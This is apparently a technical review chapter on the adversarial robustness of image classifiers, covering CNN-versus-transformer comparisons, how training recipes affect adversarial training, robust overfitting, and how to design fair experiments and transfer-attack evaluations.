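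Each model in the comparison kept its usual training recipe. The CNNs were BiT and ConvNeXt, and the transformers were ViT and Swin. ConvNeXt is a 2022 CNN that borrows design choices and training methods from transformers. All the models were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, was more accurate than Swin-B, a transformer of almost the same size, on ImageNet-A (52.6% to 49.7%), ImageNet-R (62.5% to 59.6%) and ImageNet-Sketch (48.6% to 45.1%). Its lead on ordinary images was less than one point. However, another transformer, ViT-L/16, did best of all on images whose shape and texture suggest different classes. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner across these tests and others on how well a model's confidence reflects its accuracy.

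Pinto and colleagues agree with Bai and colleagues that the early comparisons were unfair, but they disagree about shifted data, finding that modern CNNs can match transformers there. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of CNN, since Bai and colleagues tested ResNets designed in 2015 and Pinto and colleagues included ConvNeXt. Wang and colleagues also found that CNNs can match transformers on shifted data, using redesigned ResNets and the same training recipe for both. But the main experiments in the Pinto and Wang papers, both from 2022, concern shifted data, so they neither confirm nor refute the results on adversarial attacks.

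### Is an identical recipe a fair one?

The objection by Pinto and colleagues applies to any shared recipe. Write R(A, T) for the score of architecture A with recipe T. A comparison with a shared recipe measures

$$D(T) = R(\text{ViT},T) - R(\text{CNN},T)$$

while a comparison of each family at its best measures

$$D^{*} = \max_T R(\text{ViT},T) - \max_T R(\text{CNN},T)$$

The two can disagree, and D(T) can even change sign with the recipe. For example, in the clean accuracies given in the first section, the transformer DeiT-S is 0.7 points behind ResNet-50 with recipe A2 and 0.8 points ahead with T2. With the better recipe for each model, DeiT-S is 0.5 points ahead.

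Changing the recipe can also change robustness. When Bai and colleagues replaced SGD with AdamW for ResNet-50, its ImageNet-C error rose from 56.9 to 59.3. In their adversarial training runs, DeiT-S was 8 points more accurate under PGD than the ReLU version of ResNet-50 when each had its own recipe. When DeiT-S was trained with the CNN's recipe, its accuracy under PGD fell to 31.9%, just below ResNet-50's 32.3%. Wang and colleagues' shared DeiT recipe has a similar drawback, because it gives ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 78.4%, two points lower than the A1 recipe does.

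Comparing each family with its best recipe also has problems. Nobody can try every recipe, so the family that has received more tuning has an advantage. Researchers also design published recipes for clean accuracy, and the recipe that maximises it may not produce the most robust model. And if ConvNeXt does well with its own recipe, the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of its training. Pinto and colleagues similarly warn that the interplay between design and optimisation is poorly understood.

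Even the way test images are preprocessed can change a model's measured accuracy. In a supplementary test by Pinto and colleagues, a different preprocessing pipeline raised one BiT model's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 11.0% to 26.9%.

Training both models with a shared recipe shows what an architectural change does under those conditions, but tuning each model's recipe separately is more useful for deciding which model to use. Bai and colleagues took an intermediate approach by searching for the best ResNet-50 recipe. They chose the recipe by its results on shifted data, which favoured the CNN, yet DeiT-S still did better. However, they searched only a few optimisers, schedules and augmentations, and training the ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with DeiT's recipe gave better results than their chosen recipe on two of the three datasets.

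### Where the question stands

The early claim that vision transformers are inherently harder to fool than CNNs has lost much of its support. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* states that, with ordinary training, transformers are no more robust than CNNs under the popular types of attack. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, also describe transformers as vulnerable "much like" CNNs, but they analyze a simplified transformer theoretically and do not compare the two families.

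Vatsa, Jain and Singh (2024), in *Adventures of Trustworthy Vision-Language Models*, point out that most comparisons use attacks originally designed for CNNs. An attack that exploits attention might find more adversarial examples for transformers, so their measured robustness could be too high. This matters more at the tiny budgets where differences are visible than at 4/255, where standard attacks already reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks of both kinds to zero.

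At those budgets, the best-matched result for ordinary networks is still DeiT-S's 4-point lead under AutoAttack. The cause of that lead is unknown. Bai and colleagues already trained ResNet-50s with every combination of the transformer's augmentations for the patch test. Running AutoAttack on those networks at the same budget of 0.001 would show whether augmentation explains the lead. Adding a ConvNeXt of similar size, trained once with its own recipe and once with DeiT's, would show whether the lead also holds against modern CNNs.

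## Do the same ingredients help when a model is trained on adversarial examples?

Adversarial training is the usual way to keep a network usefully accurate at perturbation budgets such as 4/255 or 8/255, where ordinarily trained networks fall to about zero. The other ingredients of the recipe still matter, but their effects can differ from those in ordinary training. CutMix adds about 3 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 if the weights are averaged during training. On ImageNet, one transformer loses more than 9 points with heavy augmentation. A small change in weight decay can have a larger effect than a new training method.

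### The objective

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low on the worst allowed perturbation of each training image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

At each update, an attack such as PGD perturbs the images to approximately maximise the loss, and the optimiser then reduces the loss on those perturbed images. The CIFAR-10 studies below mostly use ten attack steps during training. The ImageNet studies of transformers use one or two, because each step needs another pass through the network.

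Adversarial training makes each image harder to learn, because the network must give the right label throughout a small neighbourhood around it. Strong augmentation adds to the difficulty, so the network may fail to fit the data. On a small dataset, the network is at greater risk of memorising the perturbed training images than of underfitting, and augmentation may help prevent this. The recipe also affects the attack used in training. If an ingredient makes the gradients less informative, the attack finds weaker adversarial examples, and the network learns to resist only those.

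### Robust overfitting

In standard training, practitioners often train for as long as they can, because accuracy on test images rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that long adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150 and tested the network with ten-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept getting better at resisting attacks on its training images. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

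The table gives robust accuracy on test images at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset | Budget | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet run started from a publicly released model, and its final accuracy fluctuated by about 9 points. Under the L2 norm, the drop on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent overfitting, and their best checkpoints were worse than the step schedule's best. Larger networks also overfitted, although they were more robust overall.

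Early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint from before the decline, recovers most of the loss. It also makes some earlier progress look smaller. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training described in the section on distillation, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement on plain adversarial training. That figure came from a checkpoint saved just after the learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy dropped to 49.4%. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, the same architecture reached 57.7% under the same type of attack.

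Choosing the checkpoint by its test accuracy would overstate the result, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing it with 1,000 held-out training images. An 18-layer ResNet chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Cutout and Mixup added almost nothing to early stopping, with best checkpoints at 53.3% and 53.7%. Only extra data clearly helped, with the best checkpoint reaching 59.8% after 500,000 images labelled by another classifier were added.

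Overfitting doesn't have to be harmful in theory. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues analyse a small transformer on artificial images, in which one patch carries a class signal of length ‖μ‖ and the others contain random noise of size σ. If the signal is strong enough for the number of training images, the network can fit its adversarial training examples almost perfectly and still have a robust test error of at most

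$$\exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where τ is the budget for each patch and C is a constant. The attacker in effect shortens the signal by τ. Larger perturbations also disable attention during training, so the transformer behaves like a linear model. Photographs don't separate neatly into signal and noise patches, and the losses in the table show that overfitting on real images is often far from harmless.

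### Why augmentation needs weight averaging

Rice and colleagues were one of three groups who had found that augmentation beyond random crops did not improve adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that it does help when combined with weight averaging. This technique keeps a running average θ′ of the weights, which replaces the final weights at test time:

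$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The decay rate τ was set to 0.999, so the average covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or about ten epochs. If the network overfits during those epochs, the average includes weights that are getting worse. CutMix kept robust accuracy steady after the learning-rate cut, so all the weights in the average remained useful.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 400 epochs, using a separate validation set for early stopping in each run. They attacked it at 8/255 with the two PGD variants from AutoAttack, followed by the MultiTargeted attack.

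| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Padding and random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

The figure for CutMix without averaging follows from the paper's results for pairs of networks. CutMix was slightly worse than random crops without averaging, which agrees with the earlier negative findings, but 3 points better with it. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, therefore says that its results contradict the three previous studies only "to some extent". Random crops, the oldest and simplest augmentation, had a larger effect than CutMix with or without averaging.

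Rebuffi and colleagues explain the benefit by comparing averaged weights to an ensemble. If the network's output changes almost linearly between nearby sets of weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, then

$$f_{\bar\theta}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\theta_k}(x)$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the weights. An ensemble helps when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. Three snapshots from one CutMix run had similar robust accuracy, but each made an average of 888 errors on the 10,000 test images that neither of the others made. Longer averages always helped with CutMix. With random crops, the best decay rate was 0.9925, which covers only about the last 130 updates, and longer averages took in too many overfitted weights.

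The gain from CutMix also depends on network size. On an 18-layer ResNet, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6. On the largest WideResNet, it raised robust accuracy by 2.9 points and clean accuracy by 1.2. A small network may not have enough capacity to both learn mixed images and resist perturbations.

Mixup added only 0.9 points. It worked best with light blending (α = 0.2), while CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs augmentations that preserve fine local detail, which CutMix leaves intact inside each region but Mixup blurs everywhere.

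The improvement holds under the full AutoAttack. The largest network reached 60.07% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.20% for the previous best model trained without extra data. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture improved from 30.03% to 32.43%. The gain was only half a point on SVHN, where images often contain several digits and pasted patches can make the label ambiguous.

### Weight decay can matter more than the method

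*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined the settings behind more than 20 published versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Weight decay was 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005, training ran for 30 to 300 epochs, and learning-rate schedules varied widely. Most of the papers aimed to show that a new method was better, so the differences in settings could have affected their conclusions.

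To measure the effect, Pang and colleagues retrained one WideResNet with different settings. The next table gives its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

TRADES beat plain adversarial training by about 2 points when both used the same weight decay. Raising the weight decay added about 3 points to each method. Plain adversarial training with the higher weight decay therefore beat TRADES with the lower one, so a researcher who copied each method's settings from a different paper could have wrongly ranked plain adversarial training above TRADES.

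With weight decay of 0.0001, plain adversarial training reached only 46.43% robust accuracy, almost 6 points below the result at 0.0005. Clean accuracy would not have revealed this drop, since it stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three values. Networks with low weight decay learned faster at first but overfitted sooner. Cutting the learning rate before they overfitted did not remove the advantage of higher weight decay.

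This differs from what Zimmer and Karame found in standard training, where very low weight decay made a network harder to fool with transferred examples. Pang and colleagues used mostly white-box attacks, so the results don't conflict, but a setting that helps in one case may not help in the other.

Several other settings had effects that are easy to misread:

- **Batch size.** Raising the batch from 128 to 512 at a fixed learning rate lowered the WideResNet's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.6% to 50.2%. Scaling the learning rate with the batch brought it back to 55.5%, so most of the loss came from a learning rate that no longer suited the batch.
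- **Optimiser.** An 18-layer ResNet reached 48.5% under AutoAttack with SGD, 44.0% with Adam and 42.4% with AdamW. Both adaptive optimisers used a single starting rate of 0.0001 and a schedule designed for SGD, so better tuning might narrow the gap.
- **Label smoothing.** Moderate smoothing raised accuracy under AutoAttack by up to 0.8 points. This is tiny beside the gains that heavy smoothing seemed to give in standard training, but those disappeared under stronger attacks.
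- **Attack strength during training.** Using fewer attack steps early in training raised the ResNet's clean accuracy from 82.5% to as much as 86.6%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than a point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 2 points.

Findings about activation functions can carry over poorly between datasets. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 9 points in the ImageNet ResNet-50 trained by Bai and colleagues. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the same replacement lowered accuracy under PGD from 53.6% to 52.2%, though another smooth function, Softplus, raised it slightly.

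### Transformers and heavy augmentation

Vision transformers normally need heavy augmentation to reach high clean accuracy on ImageNet, so Bai and colleagues kept it when they first tried adversarial training on DeiT-S. Training collapsed, and the network had only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD at 4/255. They concluded that combining RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix with adversarial perturbations made the images too hard to learn. They fixed this by starting with weak augmentation and strengthening it over the first ten epochs, which raised that accuracy to about 44%.

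Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, argue for removing most of this augmentation. They worked mainly with XCiT, a transformer whose attention mixes feature channels instead of patches. To find a recipe, they trained 32 models on 100 ImageNet classes, including one for every combination of Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random erasing. Removing all four raised robust accuracy from 35.4% to 39.2% and clean accuracy from 56.6% to 66.8%.

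They then applied their changes one after another on full ImageNet, keeping only crops, flips and colour jitter as augmentation. The table shows the results for XCiT-S12 (26 million parameters) under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transformer recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Budget raised gradually over ten epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
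| Heavy augmentation also removed | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| Weight decay also raised from 0.05 to 0.5 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Removing the heavy augmentation accounts for over 9 of the 13 points gained. The order of the changes could affect how much each one seems to contribute. For example, Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that higher weight decay helps because it replaces some of the regularisation that augmentation had provided.

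They compared their recipe directly with the augmentation warm-up on DeiT-S. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.7% with heavy augmentation throughout, 35.5% with Bai and colleagues' warm-up and 37.9% with the light recipe. Their own run with heavy augmentation did not collapse, which they attribute to a longer learning-rate warm-up. Warming up the augmentation therefore helped, but it wasn't necessary to prevent collapse, and the light recipe was more accurate. The light recipe's 2.4-point advantage may not come from augmentation alone, because weight decay and the budget schedule also changed.

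The result also casts doubt on one of Bai and colleagues' explanations. DeiT-S did badly when they trained it with a CNN's recipe, which they blamed partly on the lack of strong augmentation. But the light recipe also lacks strong augmentation, and it works well while keeping AdamW. The switch from AdamW to SGD, which they also blamed, is the more likely cause.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained four architectures with both recipes, once on adversarial examples and once on ordinary images. Their comparison is the most direct evidence that the same ingredients can have opposite effects.

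| Architecture | Standard training, clean: usual recipe | Standard training, clean: light recipe | Adversarial training, AutoAttack: usual recipe | Adversarial training, AutoAttack: light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.53% | 78.96% | 28.70% | 41.78% |
| DeiT-S | 74.61% | 73.38% | 32.70% | 37.90% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 79.87% | 77.70% | 0.08% (collapsed) | 44.44% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 76.84% | 75.74% | 34.08% | 34.72% |

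The light recipe lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points for every architecture in standard training. In adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy for all of them without lowering clean accuracy. PoolFormer, which replaces attention with simple pooling, gained the least. It was trained with the old weight decay of 0.05 because training was unstable at the higher value.

ConvNeXt-T, a CNN, did best of the four. With the light recipe it beat DeiT-S and XCiT-S12, which are of similar size, but with the usual transformer recipe it would have looked useless for adversarial training. Any ranking of CNNs and transformers after adversarial training therefore depends heavily on the recipe.

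The gains may be partly because the attack used in training worked better. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks with few steps were more effective throughout training on an XCiT with the light recipe than on one with the usual recipe. The strength of the training attack mattered for the largest XCiT. Trained with a one-step attack, it had 43.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 45.2% for a model half its size. It did better than the smaller model under ten-step PGD, so a PGD test would have hidden the problem. Training with a two-step attack raised its accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.6%. When the paper was submitted in 2022, the leading ImageNet entry on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, had 38.1%.

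A difference in the risk of overfitting may explain why these results seem to conflict with the benefit of CutMix on CIFAR-10. Rebuffi and colleagues trained on 50,000 small images for 400 epochs, which gives a large network many chances to memorise each one. Debenedetti and colleagues trained on 1.28 million images for 100 epochs, so their networks were probably more at risk of underfitting. They also combined several strong augmentations, whereas the CIFAR-10 result is for CutMix alone. Rice and colleagues found that long training can cause severe robust overfitting on ImageNet too, so CutMix with weight averaging might help in longer ImageNet runs.

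### Adversarial pretraining

A network can also be trained on adversarial examples during pretraining, without labels. The attack then raises the loss of the pretraining task. In contrastive learning, for example, it searches for a perturbation that makes the network's representations of two views of the same image as different as possible, and the network is trained to match them anyway. Qi and Shah warn that "adversarial pretraining" is often meant to improve clean accuracy on later tasks instead, by perturbing internal features or making the pretraining task harder. The name therefore does not imply that a model resists attacks.

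Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested three pretraining tasks on CIFAR-10: predicting how far an image has been rotated, reordering shuffled patches, and choosing the right patch to fill a gap (Selfie). They combined no pretraining, standard pretraining and adversarial pretraining with several kinds of fine-tuning. Selfie was the best single task. With adversarial pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning, it raised robust accuracy by 3.83 points and clean accuracy by 1.3 points over adversarial training from scratch.

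Most of the robustness came from adversarial fine-tuning, and pretraining mainly made that stage faster. After Selfie pretraining, fine-tuning reached its best robust accuracy in 50 epochs, compared with 99 for training from scratch, though the 50 epochs don't include pretraining. Fine-tuning the whole network generally worked better than training only a classifier on top of the pretrained features.

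An ensemble of three fine-tuned models, one for each pretraining task, reached 54.64% robust accuracy and 86.04% clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that its robust accuracy was 3.59 points higher than that of Selfie alone, which implies about 51% for Selfie and 47% for training from scratch. The figure for training from scratch looks low, because Rice and colleagues' early-stopped 18-layer ResNet, a smaller network, had 53.1% under ten-step PGD. The attacks may not be equally strong, but better-tuned training from scratch might have matched or exceeded the gain from pretraining with a single task.

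MIMIR applies the same approach to masked pretraining. Standard masked pretraining on raw pixels had produced unusually fragile classifiers, so a fair test would need to adversarially fine-tune two models, one from standard masked pretraining and one from the adversarial version, with equal total compute.

### How the gains compare with those from standard training

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the choice of recipe changed the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained XCiT-S12 by 13 points. Recipes had no similar effect under standard training at that budget, where Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both scored zero.

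CutMix adds 3 points to adversarial training with weight averaging, and this gain holds under AutoAttack at 8/255. It matters more than some larger gains in standard training that depend on a weak attack, such as the 23 points CutMix adds under one-step FGSM.

Using adversarial training at all has a larger effect than the rest of the recipe. Even with the poorly suited transformer recipe, XCiT-S12 kept 28.7% accuracy at 4/255. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy under every recipe here. With 100 epochs of standard training, XCiT-S12 reached 80.4% clean accuracy, 8 points more than its best adversarially trained version.

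## How can a comparison separate the recipe from everything else?

Many of the disagreements in earlier sections come from comparisons that changed two or more things at once. To measure the effect of a single change, a researcher needs networks that differ in that one thing and as little else as possible.

### Choosing the question

The design depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who asks whether ViTs are more robust than CNNs could mean any of these questions:

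- **Same recipe:** if both networks use recipe T, which is more robust? The answer isolates the architecture, but only for that recipe.
- **Best recipe for each:** if each network uses the recipe that suits it best, which is more robust? This matters to someone about to train a model.
- **Models as released:** which of two downloadable models is more robust? This matters to someone who will use one of them unchanged, but the answer doesn't show whether the architecture or the recipe is responsible.

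To measure the effect of the recipe, the researcher holds the architecture fixed and compares two recipes.

Comparing architectures under their best recipes also requires a definition of "best". Researchers should give every architecture the same number of trial runs, choose among the runs using images outside the test set, and say whether they chose by clean or robust accuracy.

### A two-by-two example

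Suppose a researcher trains a CNN and a ViT, each with an old recipe and a new one, then measures each model's robust accuracy with AutoAttack at one small perturbation budget. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | old | 76% | 20% |
| CNN | new | 80% | 32% |
| ViT | old | 72% | 18% |
| ViT | new | 76% | 36% |

A paper that tests only the CNN with the old recipe and the ViT with the new one will find that the ViT leads by 16 points. In a table with architectures as rows and recipes as columns, these two results lie on a diagonal. The paper might credit the whole gap to the ViT's architecture, but all four results together give a different answer. The main effect of each factor is its average effect over both settings of the other:

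$$\text{Recipe: } \tfrac12\big[(32-20)+(36-18)\big]=15 \qquad \text{Architecture: } \tfrac12\big[(18-20)+(36-32)\big]=1$$

The gap between the ViT with the new recipe and the CNN with the old one always equals the sum of the two main effects, here 15 points for the recipe and 1 for the architecture. With only those two networks, no statistical method can split that sum. Comparing the other two networks would be just as misleading, because the CNN with the new recipe beats the ViT with the old one by 14 points.

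The new recipe also helps the ViT more than the CNN. The difference between the two gains is the interaction:

$$(36-18)-(32-20)=6$$

Because of this interaction, the ViT is 2 points behind with the old recipe and 4 points ahead with the new one. The average architecture effect of 1 point describes neither case, so a paper should report all four results.

Interactions this large occur in practice. In Rebuffi and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, the interaction between CutMix and weight averaging is about 4 points, while CutMix's main effect is about 1 point.

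### Why matching clean accuracy can mislead

In the invented example, the CNN with the old recipe and the ViT with the new one both have 76% clean accuracy. A researcher who matched networks on clean accuracy to make the comparison fair would choose these two and report the misleading 16-point gap.

Clean accuracy depends on both the architecture and the training recipe. A less accurate architecture can match a more accurate one only with a better recipe, so matching accuracy creates a difference in recipe. This happened at the starting point of Bai and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S. Limiting a large set of models to an accuracy band, such as the 79% to 83% that Hwang and colleagues used, can have the same effect.

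Matching can also remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If a recipe makes a network more robust partly by making it more accurate, a comparison at equal accuracy leaves that part out. Shortening one network's training to equalise accuracy changes the recipe itself, which was one of the objections to the matched DeiT-S.

Filtering surrogates by accuracy can exclude the most useful ones. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which a surrogate with low clean accuracy produced the most transferable examples.

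It is usually better to report the unmatched difference first and plot clean accuracy against robust accuracy for every network. A matched comparison can follow as a check, as long as the paper lists each matched network's recipe.

### Matching data and compute

Data and compute are easier to match because the researcher sets them before training. The networks should train on the same images at the same resolution. A distilled network also depends indirectly on its teacher's training data, so the teacher counts as part of the recipe.

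Training runs with the same number of epochs can use different amounts of compute. An epoch of SAM takes about twice as much compute as one of SGD, and an epoch of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much. Comparing a 100-epoch SAM run with SGD runs of 100 and 200 epochs would show whether SAM does better than using the same compute to train longer with SGD. Longer training can also make a network worse, as in robust overfitting, so every run should use the same rule for choosing a checkpoint.

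### Recording where the weights came from

Researchers who use downloaded models can record the training recipe even though they can't choose it. Wang and colleagues note in their review that the newer torchvision ResNets use stronger augmentation and are more robust, and they recommend loading these models with `weights="DEFAULT"`. Since the default can change between versions, it is safer to specify the full name of the weights and the library version.

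Changing a model's weights can also change the results of the same attack. Some strong augmentations make a network a worse surrogate, so updating the ResNet-50 weights in a benchmark might lower the measured transfer rates for every attack.

Adversarial examples made on one network may also fool another because both were fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, whatever their fine-tuning recipes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, where they kept the classifier the same and changed only the purifier, which tries to remove perturbations before an image reaches the classifier. Examples made with weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones, which suggests that the shared classifier alone did not determine transfer. A recipe study could run the same kind of control by including pairs that share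 pretrained weights but have very different fine-tuning.

### One ingredient at a time or every combination

Changing one ingredient at a time takes few runs, but the result depends on the starting recipe. Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with all eight combinations of RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, and tested the models against patch attacks. Adding Mixup to a recipe with no strong augmentation raised accuracy under attack by 11.8 points, but adding it to one that already had RandAugment and CutMix lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

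In a full factorial design, researchers train a model with every combination of ingredients, which takes $2^k$ recipes for k ingredients that are either on or off. In a fractional design, they train only some of the combinations. With three ingredients, for example, they could train four recipes, three with a single ingredient each and one with all three. Each ingredient is then present in half the runs, but its effect can't be separated from the interaction between the other two.

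The same eight results show how badly this can go wrong. The table gives the average effect of each augmentation, calculated once from all eight recipes and once from only those four.

| Augmentation | Effect from all eight recipes | Effect from four recipes |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | +20.7 points | +21.0 points |
| Mixup | +1.5 points | +3.4 points |
| RandAugment | +4.2 points | −3.9 points |

The four-recipe design estimates CutMix's effect almost correctly but makes RandAugment look harmful. Mixup and CutMix work much worse together than their separate effects would suggest, and with only four recipes, that loss is subtracted from RandAugment's estimated effect. Fractional designs like this one are useful for finding large effects, but small effects need to be checked by running the missing combinations.

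A comparison of SGD and AdamW should tune learning rate and weight decay equally thoroughly for each optimiser. The paper should then state that its result applies to tuned optimisers.

### Using several seeds

Training the same model again with a different random seed shows how much results vary when nothing else changes. Clean accuracy barely varied for a ResNet-50 trained with the A2 recipe, but transfer rates can vary by several points.

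If robust accuracy varies between seeds with standard deviation s, and each of the four cells in a two-by-two design has n seeds, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}(\text{main effect})=\frac{s}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \text{SE}(\text{interaction})=\frac{2s}{\sqrt n}$$

With s = 2 points and five seeds, the standard error is 0.9 points for a main effect and 1.8 points for the interaction. In the invented example, the 15-point recipe effect would be far beyond chance and the 6-point interaction fairly clear, but the 1-point architecture effect could easily be noise. Estimating an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many seeds.

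A larger test set gives a more precise score for one trained network, but it can't show how a second training run would have turned out.

### Measuring robustness the same way for every network

Researchers should plot robust accuracy over a range of budgets, because a large budget can reduce every network's accuracy to 0% and hide the differences between networks. The range should include budgets at which every network's robust accuracy is well above zero and well below its clean accuracy.

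The attack must also be strong enough for every network. After ten PGD steps, one network's accuracy may have stopped falling while another's would keep falling for fifty more. Researchers can check this by adding steps and random restarts until no network's accuracy drops further, then running the full AutoAttack.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that extra steps can make some transfer attacks less successful. They recommend plotting transfer success against the number of steps to show whether an attack has yet to converge or has overfitted to its surrogate. A comparison at one step count may be misleading, because the ranking of two surrogates could change between step 10 and step 100.

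Attack settings can also affect which method appears strongest. Some newer attacks average gradients over several altered copies of each image, but the papers that introduced them tested older attacks with only one copy. When Zhao and colleagues gave similar attacks the same number of copies, an early method called DI outperformed all its successors. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* also finds that some methods need more reasonable and thorough tests. In a study of recipes, the attack should be identical for every surrogate, including the number of copies.

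Transfer attacks can also reveal gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests starting with a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. For a recipe study, a natural surrogate is the same architecture trained with an ordinary recipe.

DiffPure, a purifier that uses an image-generating diffusion model, appeared more robust to white-box attacks than adversarial training in its original tests. Zhao and colleagues then used transfer attacks to fool it with perturbations within the claimed limits.

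Surviving a transfer attack is only weak evidence that a model is robust. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that the attack's success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate model is to the target, so a target may resist attacks made on one surrogate and still be easy to fool. It is safest to count an image as robustly classified only if every attack, including the transfer attacks, failed on it.

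File formats can also affect the result. The review by Wang and colleagues recommends saving adversarial images as ordinary PNG or JPEG files before testing them, because real attackers often have to use such files. PNG is better for comparing recipes because JPEG compression changes pixel values, which may weaken a perturbation or push it over the budget. Wang, Zheng and colleagues test JPEG compression as a defence. Neither format suits budgets below 1/255.

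### Which images count in a transfer test

Studies disagree about which images to include when measuring an attack's success rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) and the review by Wang and colleagues both average over all images, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* counts a success only if both the surrogate and the target mislabel the adversarial image. Zhao and colleagues used only images that all four of their models classified correctly before the attack, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues apply the same rule to all the systems they compare.

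Using one set of images that every model classifies correctly gives every pair of models the same test. But the set shrinks as researchers add models, and the remaining images are probably the easier ones. As a check, researchers can also compare each pair on all the images that both of its models classify correctly.

The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking even when researchers agree on which images are eligible. In another invented case, a researcher attacks one target with adversarial examples from two surrogates, P and Q, and every example that fools the target also fools the surrogate that produced it.

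| | Surrogate P | Surrogate Q |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images that fool the surrogate | 900 | 500 |
| Images that fool the target | 450 | 350 |
| Success as a share of eligible images | 45% | 35% |
| Success as a share of images that fool the surrogate | 50% | 70% |

P is better for an attacker who wants to fool the target as often as possible. Examples that fool Q are more likely to transfer, but there are fewer of them. Q might be an adversarially trained network that an attacker can fool only on the easiest images, which the target would also misclassify more easily. The last row therefore compares the surrogates on different images. To remove that difference, the researcher could also compare them on only the images where the attack fools both.

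Wang, Zheng and colleagues use another denominator for robust targets. They divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a white-box attack on the target itself:

$$\text{normalised transfer}=\frac{\text{transfer success on the target}}{\text{white-box success on the target}}$$

Dividing a network's transfer success rate by its white-box success rate can reverse a ranking of targets. If transferred examples fool an ordinary network on 40% of images and white-box examples fool it on 100%, its score is 0.4. If the rates for a robust network are 30% and 50%, its score is 0.6. The robust network is harder to fool with either attack, but its transfer rate is a larger share of its white-box rate. A weak white-box attack would inflate the score, and a score above 1 would be a warning sign of gradient masking. Papers that use this measure should also report both rates.

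### Choosing surrogates, targets and budgets

A transfer study should report how often each surrogate's examples fool the surrogate itself, and give the two directions of every pair separately.

The comparison should also test each surrogate recipe against targets trained with the same recipe and with different ones. Awad and colleagues found an interaction of about 29 points between the surrogate's training and the target's. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that transfer can be weak between a robust and a non-robust network of the same architecture, and stronger between robust networks of different architectures. When the surrogate and target share a recipe, they should come from separate training runs.

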